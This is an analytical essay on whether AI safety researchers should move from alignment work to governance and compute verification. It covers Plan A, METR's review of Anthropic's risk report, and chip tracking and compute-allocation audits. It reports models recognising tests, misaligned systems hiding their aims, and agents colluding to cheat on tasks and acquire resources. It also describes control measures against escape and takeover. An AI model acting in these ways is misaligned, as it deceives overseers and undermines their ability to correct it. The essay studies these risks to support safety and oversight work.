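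Carlsmith therefore does not treat automating alignment research as a substitute for limits on capabilities. He calls such restraint extremely important but doubts the world can manage a long global pause. He thinks automated alignment research matters most if restraint gains only a little time. On his account, an engineer who helped secure even one extra year at the right moment would also have multiplied the value of alignment research.

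### Researchers do best where they are already expert

Someone who has spent years on alignment has built up skills, working habits, and a sense of which ideas have already failed. Switching fields throws some of that away, and the loss matters most when time is short. If dangerous systems are four years away and retraining takes one year, a person who switches has three productive years instead of four. A year of governance work must then be worth at least a third more than a year of alignment work to justify the move. If dangerous systems are only two years away, it must be worth twice as much. People who expect alignment to fail because time is running out therefore also have reason to be wary of long retraining.

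However, expertise is valuable only where progress is possible. If alignment is close to impossible, three years of mildly useful governance work are better than four years of skilled but futile alignment work. Students who have not yet specialised also give up very little by choosing governance. The argument from expertise applies best to experienced researchers who think their own field still has a reasonable chance of success.

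Some alignment researchers can also move into governance work with little retraining. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, where he will help assess how safe companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Someone who has studied misbehaving models inside a company can use that experience to investigate them for an outside organization. The same experience is much less useful for designing a tamper-proof chip, so the need to retrain is a stronger argument against moving into hardware work than against leaving alignment.

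### What METR's October review found

How much another alignment researcher can add depends partly on what the field has achieved. The most informative outside judgement of this in 2026 was a review of Anthropic's claims about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

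Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, partly because of what Anthropic had learned from earlier models and from training processes it deliberately designed to go wrong. The report lists ways it could be mistaken, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies changing suddenly as they grow.

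Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

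This gives some support to people who favour limits. If today's models are safe because they are weak, they will lose that protection as they improve, and a limit on capabilities would preserve it. They may be losing it quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

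An alignment researcher can point out that people can work on the faults Jurkovic and colleagues found. Better monitoring would help, and so would tests that models cannot recognise. METR had already raised the problem of models recognising tests in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). Researchers have not solved it in the seven months since, but they may still do so with more people or more time.

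The review cannot settle whether alignment is very hard, because it covers models that existed in July 2026 and the question depends on much more capable ones. It does count against the most optimistic view, that existing techniques are already enough, because outside reviewers might then have been able to base their agreement on those techniques.

### Whether alignment is proving easier than people expected

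Some people think alignment has turned out to be much easier than the field expected around 2015. Researchers then often argued that any capable system with a goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once off. They also worried that AI would carry out instructions too literally. Language models have since learned to reason about many subjects, pursue goals when asked and explain what a shutdown would mean. They have mostly done what people intended, without trying to avoid being switched off. People who hold this view consider that a fair test of the pessimistic predictions, and think the predictions failed.

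Others replied that the test was unfair. Early language models could barely pursue a goal and did little sustained reasoning, so the old arguments never applied to them. The agents of 2026 are a better test, and the results are mixed. Models still understand what people mean far better than many researchers once feared, but it is no longer plausible to call them harmless by default. Yudkowsky and colleagues relay a description of groups of OpenAI agents that worked together during the summer to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins. That is somewhat reassuring, since open misbehaviour is easier to correct.

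If alignment is easy, tools for halting AI are less necessary, but another alignment researcher would also add little, because existing methods would be nearly sufficient. The remaining dangers would come from people who misuse AI systems that work as intended, or from governments that use them in war or go to war over them. A researcher worried about those dangers might still choose governance, though of a different kind. The case for staying in alignment is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the problem is somewhere between nearly solved and nearly hopeless.

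## Whether the two kinds of work replace or need each other

In the arguments for switching and for staying, the two fields compete for the same engineers. On a third view, each field makes the other more valuable. A limit on AI development gives alignment researchers time they may not otherwise have, but it only postpones the danger if no one uses that time for alignment research.

### How a delay multiplies alignment research

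Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on LessWrong in 2022 that anyone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work, including the best ones, who they thought might be more than 50 times as valuable as a median researcher. A median researcher might therefore achieve more by buying time for exceptional colleagues than by doing alignment research. They thought only about 20% of alignment researchers were working on buying time, and recommended that about 40–60% do so. They mostly suggested ways to influence AI companies, such as explaining the risks to them or building tests that might persuade them to hold back a dangerous model.

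The same argument is a reason not to move every alignment researcher to work on limits. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand alignment researchers have five years before dangerous systems arrive, and that progress depends on the total researcher-years they put in, which would be 5,000. Suppose also that each person who leaves to work on limits delays those systems by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. If 250 leave, the other 750 have seven and a half years and put in 5,625 researcher-years. If 500 leave, the other 500 have ten years and put in 5,000, the same as if nobody had left. If everyone leaves, dangerous systems arrive after fifteen years, but nobody does alignment research in that time.

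The value of a year's delay also depends on when it happens. Larsen and his co-authors most wanted a year just before dangerous systems arrive, when the field would be larger and know how those systems work. By then, AI assistants might make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable. People who agree about this can still disagree about when to start. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion published by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20% and thought it too early to pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%.

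A limit can also help developers use safety methods they already have. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared AI to cars, which cannot be safe if the manufacturer spends nothing on seat belts. Aligning a powerful system may take extra months or computing power that a company in a close race cannot spare. On this account, some alignment research has no effect until somebody slows the race.

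### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the fullest statement of this view, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The project is recommending this course rather than predicting it, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

The governments reach their deal in 2029. Each lets the other inspect the data centres that hold nearly all its AI chips, and companies have to publish their AI research. The companies then train more capable systems under a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, when the systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal began,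 so that nobody could resume the race with far more chips than before. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, still worries that the extra chips would be "dry tinder" for a faster race.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the pause comes at that level. Systems about as capable as top experts may be similar enough to today's that existing alignment methods would more or less work on them. If the methods fail, people would rely on control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if it wants to. They would keep the systems in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments would not allow anyone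 to build one until they had an alignment method they could trust.

Kokotajlo expects the work to take years because a capable system that knew it was misaligned could hide this until it no longer needed to. Researchers might also have to stop several times and retrain a system with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for people working without AI help, but that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might finish in a few years.

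Plan A therefore depends on the automated alignment research that Carlsmith described and shares its weak point, which is that people would have to judge whether the AI systems' arguments were sound. In a reply on the Alignment Forum to a reader of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that making AI systems good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan's advantage over an unregulated race is that many people would have years to examine the systems before trusting them.

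Supporters of a delay do not want it to last much longer than necessary, mainly because the deal might collapse. Astral Codex Ten gives two precedents: the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A covert project might also catch up after a decade or more. Eventually chips and algorithms might improve so much that a university could train a dangerous system on its own hardware. Alignment research allows the parties to end the delay before any of this happens.

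Even Plan A's authors consider it dangerous and unlikely to be adopted. They give a 5–20% chance that governments adopt it or something like it, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments adopt Plan A.

### The rival plans

The scenario contrasts Plan A with four other courses the United States might take. The table defines each course as Mowshowitz's review does and lists the time it would leave for alignment research.

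| Plan | What happens | Time for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down | About ten years |
| B | The US fights China and sabotages rival projects | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leading developer spends its lead on safety | One to twelve months |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Almost none |
| S | Governments shut down frontier development | A few years at least, possibly indefinite |

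Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the forecasters consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%. The figure for Plan C comes from the project's notes on how a responsible company should behave if it has a small lead and no treaty. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the notes say that misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows their advice. They describe Plan C as a way to make the best of too little time, and recommend using AI systems to gain more time, for instance by designing better ways to verify an international agreement.

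Some other proposals might work as well as Plan A. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists an indefinite halt, a treaty capping each country's stock or purchases of AI chips, and a single international project that stays well ahead of everyone else. Another option is for each country to regulate its own companies first and seek a treaty later. A researcher who builds verification tools need not choose among these, since any agreement between countries would require a way to find chips and check how their owners use them. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Plan A scenario, thinks strong verification and transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

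### Ngo's critique

The AI Futures Project paid the researcher Richard Ngo to criticise drafts of the scenario, and Ngo published his remaining objections when the scenario came out. He called it an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to distinguish what its authors want from what they included for realism. For example, people in the scenario hand much of their power to AI systems in 2040, and readers cannot easily tell whether the authors think this date is ideal or only the best they can hope for.

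Ngo would prefer a much slower handover and advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because nobody can predict how fast alignment research will go. If the two kinds of work need each other because the limit gives alignment researchers time, the limit should end when they succeed, whenever that is. The authors largely agree. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Mowshowitz defends the dates as necessary for telling a story. But a politician who remembers only the title may take 2040 as a deadline.

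Ngo's objection to the focus on China matters more for what engineers should build. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble within the United States and China that both governments will become cautious for their own reasons. He fears that calling the situation a race will help make it one, and thinks a treaty would be more durable if it rested on domestic law. Mowshowitz replies that officials in Washington already think in terms of a race, and would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries. Kokotajlo has since moved partway towards Ngo's view, and now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress.

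If Ngo is right, the most urgent tools are the ones that help a government supervise companies under its own laws. Inspectors with legal powers can demand records and question staff, so they need less of the elaborate equipment that would let hostile countries check each other without revealing secrets. That equipment would become important later, when countries tried to combine their domestic rules in a treaty.

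### A small model of the choice

A simple model helps show what a researcher has to believe before switching. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A researcher-year on alignment adds *a* to the chance of a good outcome. A researcher-year on verification adds *w* × *t* × *s*, where *w* is the chance that governments seek a limit, *t* is how much the extra year raises the chance that they can verify it in time, and *s* is how much a limit that holds raises the chance of a good outcome. The three terms multiply because the work achieves nothing if any one is zero.

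Suppose that *a* is 0.00005 in a moderately hard world and only 0.000001 in a hard one. Let *t* be 0.0005 in both, so that twenty researcher-years raise the chance of working verification by one percentage point. Let *s* be 0.2 in a moderately hard world and 0.3 in a hard one, where the outlook without a limit is worse and a limit can improve it more. A researcher-year then adds the following to the chance of a good outcome.

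| Work | Moderately hard world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.00005 | 0.000001 |
| Verification, if *w* = 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000015 |
| Verification, if *w* = 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.000045 |

Let *p* be the chance that the world is hard, and assume that otherwise it is moderately hard. If *w* is 0.1, alignment is better by 0.00004 in a moderately hard world, and verification is better by 0.000014 in a hard one. The two are equal when 0.00004 × (1 − *p*) = 0.000014 × *p*, which gives *p* = 40/54, or about 74%, and verification is better only if *p* is higher than that. If *w* is 0.3, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20/64, or about 31%.

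Someone who is 90% sure that the world is hard should therefore choose verification at either value of *w*, and someone who thinks it only 20% likely should choose alignment. For people in between, the choice depends on politics. Politics alone can settle the choice when *w* is extreme. If *w* is above 0.5, verification is the better choice even if the world is certain to be only moderately hard, and if *w* is below about 0.007, alignment is better even if the world is certain to be hard.

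### What the model leaves out

The model compares one researcher-year in each field, so it cannot show how many people should move. Under the square-root rule used earlier, quadrupling the number of verification researchers would halve how much one more adds. Halving *t* raises the break-even point from 31% to 62% when *w* is 0.3. Someone who thinks a hard world is 50% likely should therefore want the field to grow, but to less than four times its present size.

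It also treats *s* as fixed, although the value of a limit depends on what people do with the time. Some of that value is unrelated to alignment. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delay would give society more time to prepare, including for job losses and for a few companies or countries gaining too much power. Limits also have drawbacks that reduce their value. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the United States' technological lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. But most of *s* comes from the chance that alignment succeeds during the delay, and alignment researchers can raise that chance.

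Suppose the figures for *a* cover only what alignment research achieves when there is no limit. If *w* is 0.3 and there is a 40% chance that governments could verify a limit, a verified limit exists in 12% of cases. If another researcher-year on alignment raises *s* by 0.0001, it adds 0.000012 to the overall chance of a good outcome. In a hard world, that is twelve times alignment's contribution in the original model, and the break-even point rises from 31% to 50%. A better chance of a limit is therefore a reason to do both kinds of work, and a pessimist who expects a treaty should not dismiss alignment research.

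How much time a limit would add is also uncertain. Larsen's best guess is that cutting the computing power available for AI research to a tenth would make a self-accelerating burst of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8. A burst that would have taken one year might then take between three and a half and eight years. If solving alignment takes five years, the same limit could provide enough time or fall well short.

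The model is least reliable when alignment is impossible in principle, because the limit would then have to last indefinitely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's own estimate of about a 48% chance that a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland's estimate for the first five years was 35–40%. Together, these figures imply that a deal that survived five years would have about a one-in-six chance of failing in the next five. At that rate, about a quarter of deals would still be working after thirty years and one in eight after fifty.

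So a limit is less useful when researchers need it to last for decades. If *s* in a hard world is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the break-even points rise from 74% to 91% and from 31% to 59%. The argument for switching is therefore strongest when alignment can't be solved in the time available but could be with another ten or twenty years. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough that a race would end badly but easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart.

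### Ways out of a halt other than alignment

Larsen also mentions lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence and human uploads as possible conditions for ending a halt and resuming AI development. A lie detector that worked on AI systems would help most if somebody had already found a way to align them but nobody could tell that it worked, because developers could then ask a system about its aims and know whether to believe the answer.

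Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhanced human intelligence as the exit. The project's alignment notes describe strong enhancement of adults as even more speculative than uploading. Changing genes before birth would be slow, since the children would need about twenty years to grow up and train. By the estimates above, more than half of all deals would have failed by then. Enhancement would also not help to align superintelligence if the task is impossible in principle.

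Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The copy could think as fast as an AI system, so people would not have to trust AI judgement on questions they cannot check. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that uploading might take three to five years once fairly powerful AI systems exist, given enormous amounts of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. The same author considers it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

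That makes uploading an awkward way to end a strict halt, which would forbid the AI systems needed to develop it quickly. It fits Plan A better, because governments would pause with capable systems already available. It is also the only one of these exits that might reduce the need for superintelligent AI rather than help people align it. People would still have to trust whoever they uploaded, and a fast-thinking copy with bad intentions could be very dangerous.

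With these exits, a limit depends less on alignment researchers. If uploading or enhancement has a fair chance of working, a limit is valuable even when ordinary people can make no progress on alignment, and some researchers who leave the field might do better to join neuroscientists than engineers working on treaties. If every exit is decades away, the parties need either a successful alignment programme or a deal that lasts longer than most arms treaties.

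### Where people would still disagree

Two researchers who agree on how hard alignment is can still reach opposite conclusions about switching if they disagree about whether the tools work. A device that reliably counts chips but cannot show what they are used for might be enough to enforce a cap on each country's computing power, but useless for enforcing a ban on certain kinds of training. The value of *t* therefore depends on which limit governments choose as well as on the engineering.

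They may also disagree about whether governments would use the tools. The authors' estimate of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it would put *w* near the lower value in the model, though including other kinds of limit would raise it. Friedman argues that verification cannot produce a deal if either side finds its share of the benefits unacceptable. In that case, even perfect tools would not change *w*. If good tools make governments more willing to negotiate, the model undervalues verification, because it counts only how much the tools help once governments already want a limit.

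The remaining disagreement is about how much one more researcher adds. If alignment is so crowded that another researcher-year adds only 0.00001 in a moderately hard world, a fifth of the figure used above, it adds the same amount in either field there when *w* is 0.1. Any chance of a hard world then favours verification. But AI systems may soon take over some of the verification work. According to the project's alignment notes, much of it suits contests where one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it, which makes the results easier to check than a philosophical argument about superintelligence. An engineer who spends 2027 on software that an AI system could write in 2028 adds little, unless governments need it in 2027. Work that takes years whoever designs it, such as manufacturing and installing new hardware, is more likely to be worth starting now.

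## Counting chips and how they are used

In compute accounting, inspectors take an inventory of the chips, then establish their allocation, which is the share of chip time that goes to each use. Inspectors need only the inventory to check a cap on how many chips a country may own, but they also need the allocation to check a cap on research or on the size of training runs, because the same chip can be used to train a model one day and to answer customers' questions the next.

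### Why small errors matter

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOPs, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOPs per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in practice. A run at that limit takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days.

Suppose the parties own 10 million such chips and declare 99% of them. The undeclared 100,000 could do the run in about 29 days if somebody gathered them in one place, so the inventory would still leave room for about one violation a month.

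The real stock is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 of the largest data centres had the capacity of 12 million H100s in July, around 27% of the world total. That implies a stock of roughly 44 million, though this is uncertain because some of those data centres were still under construction. If 1% of 44 million chips were undeclared, they could finish the run in under a week.

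How much error inspectors can tolerate depends on where the limit is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four ban training runs above a limit that ranges from 10^24 FLOPs in MIRI's draft agreement to 10^27 in two others. The table applies the assumptions above to that range.

| Largest permitted run (FLOPs) | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Time 100,000 hidden chips would need |
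|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 days |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 290 | 7 hours |

MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOPs, so smaller, unmonitored clusters could hardly break the ban on their own.

### Taking the inventory

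Outsiders can already estimate roughly how many AI chips there are and who owns them. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales figures, so Epoch AI uses the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report to estimate how many chips of each kind they sold. *AI Chip Owners* then assigns those chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases.

To add up different chips, they compare each chip's peak speed with an H100's. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect measure of what chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times. A cap in H100-equivalents could therefore let the number of working AI agents grow faster than negotiators intended.

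A register of chip owners also gives little information about who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, a range too wide for anyone to enforce a limit.

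Under an agreement, inspectors would have better evidence, because parties would declare their chips and inspectors would compare the declarations with factory and sales records and count chips on site. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips today because so few plants make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and governments would normally refuse transfers elsewhere. Chips that report their own location could help. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those plants. For now, nobody could build a secret factory capable of making leading AI chips.

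A good reason to start tracking early is that a covert project needs a certain number of chips, and the number made before tracking began would not fall as the world's stock grew. Their share of the stock would fall quickly, however. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, chips made before tracking began would be 40% of it after one year and 16% after two.

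Smuggling can leave large gaps in a chip inventory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of that year, though the smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It collected allegations that chips had been diverted from legal buyers, then adjusted for false reports and unreported cases. It separately estimated how many chips vendors were reselling inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially. Customs records also support the estimate, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while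 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect governments to manage the first two even if thresholds fall. Inspectors would watch each known chip and could cut the power to a whole site if they were unsure what was running there. Finding undeclared chips is much harder at low thresholds, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

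Records are most useful for tracing chips that belong to large owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

Satellites can usually find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of their size. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hotel's or a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A utility would also notice a steady 10-megawatt load in its electricity records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency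 mines produce such loads too.

Satellites are therefore more useful when the threshold is higher. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOPs, so a ban at that level would give analysts months to find it. A site with 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOPs in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to rely much more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

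These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000-chip figure for satellites comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

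Detection is the weakest part of enforcement, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on it. Progress on detection may be harder than on the other two problems, so an engineer might contribute more by making chip tracking cheaper than by looking for a better way to spot small data centres.

### Reporting what the chips do

Even a perfect inventory does not show whether a company is using its chips for research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check that the chips they could see were doing what the company claimed, and that the company had no other chips.

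Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI, short of turning the chips off, requires counting chips and checking how they are used. If a rule made a company wait some months before using a new model for its own research, auditors would have to check that none of the company's chips were running the model internally. They would also have to check that the company was not getting research done through the version it sold to customers, or through another company's model. A rule that only required safeguards would need monitoring too, since a company could disable the safeguards on chips that nobody monitored.

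Disclosures also make it possible to slow research, not just training runs. If a limit delays only training runs, researchers keep finding better methods that they cannot yet apply. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes, and other countries could steal the methods in the meantime.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would prepare such a report:

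1. The company logs every computing job, with the chip-hours it took, who ran it, and details such as the model, code or data involved.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with likely errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work it says does not advance capabilities.
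4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen give the example of moving compute away from capabilities research, which a company could promise or a government could require once the reports are reliable.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research that advances capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
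| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Deciding which work counts as capabilities research is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Under that definition, a cap could restrict a good deal of alignment research, since methods such as human feedback make models more useful as well as better behaved.

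*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggests a way to avoid most of the sorting. Companies would have to use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they published. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be paying for work that helped its competitors. But companies might then keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative.

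Dean and Larsen do not think the four steps are robust enough on their own. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research, two-fifths more than the cap allows. They worry most that companies will move work to computers outside the audit or label capabilities research as something else, and they think both could happen without anyone lying outright. They want companies to publish the reports through a channel where false statements are punished, such as financial filings.

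In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

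Other designs would need much the same accounting. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on companies' internal research compute, a tax that rises as they approach that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs in case companies evade the first cap.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could make its AI companies slow down now with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers for a while. Better accounting of chips and their use would make a slowdown more effective, with fewer downsides.

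### How much a cut in compute slows AI

Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which a company divides its research compute among experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

If the company loses nine-tenths of its compute, its progress at first falls to a tenth of the previous rate. It then partly recovers, because researchers keep finding better methods, though more slowly, and these make the remaining compute go further. A simplified version of the model gives the lasting slowdown *N* as

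*N* = (*r* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *r* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and *β* measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If they never become harder to find, *β* is 0 and the slowdown *N* equals *r*. If they become harder very quickly, *N* approaches 10, because better methods can no longer make up for the missing compute. For example, *r* = 2.5 and *β* = 1.7 give a slowdown of about six.

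The same reasoning applies to smaller cuts. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts with 66% of its compute on capabilities, so capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of 4.4. With the illustrative values above, progress would become about 3.2 times slower. An explosion that would have lasted six months would last 19, a gain of about 13 months. If the company secretly used 21% instead, the gain would shrink to about nine months.

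The estimate has several weak points. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The figure for how strongly research depends on experiments comes from polling AI researchers, and the model assumes this figure stays constant when research compute is cut tenfold. The model also cuts every use of research compute equally, whereas a real company would protect its most productive experiments and so lose less. But it treats AI development as one continuous training run, so it underestimates the loss for a company that had to retrain an AI from scratch.

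A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more compute as the company buys more chips. If the company's total compute grew 2.5 times a year, 15% of the total would match the original 66% after about 19 months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate this would take about 13 months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the total as well. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that most of the time gained by a constant share comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable.

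*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also supports the idea that compute matters, but it measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete, judged by how long people take to do the same task. The paper's theory implies that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will too. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. However, this is evidence about ordinary progress, and an intelligence explosion could behave differently.

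### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because a project that satellites would probably find today could soon fit in a site they would probably miss. The same paper estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 chips for 100 days now would need fewer than 10,000 after about ten months and fewer than 1,000 after less than three years.

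The decline may also come in jumps. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies regularly find improvements by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. A tenfold improvement would have the same effect as suddenly raising the threshold tenfold.

Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction brings more sites under the rules and makes undeclared ones harder to find. They could also slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting research compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, or by banning some research, as MIRI's draft would. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such bans would slow the decline.

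How well a cap on research compute works depends partly on whether researchers need a lot of compute to discover and use new algorithms. Epoch AI has tested whether the most important advances depend on compute by trying several of them on a small version of GPT-2, an old model. A covert project with few chips would gain little from advances that help only at large scale. The main threat to a threshold is advances that work at any scale, since anyone who learned of them could apply them.

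### Covert projects

A hidden project can be dangerous even if it breaks no numerical threshold, and inspectors can't expect to find every one. But a small project is slow. At the end of 2025, a tenth of OpenAI's compute was about 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than Koopmanschap and Barten think anyone could easily conceal. By Larsen's estimate, a project of that size would take about six times as long as OpenAI to get through an intelligence explosion. The delay gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it.

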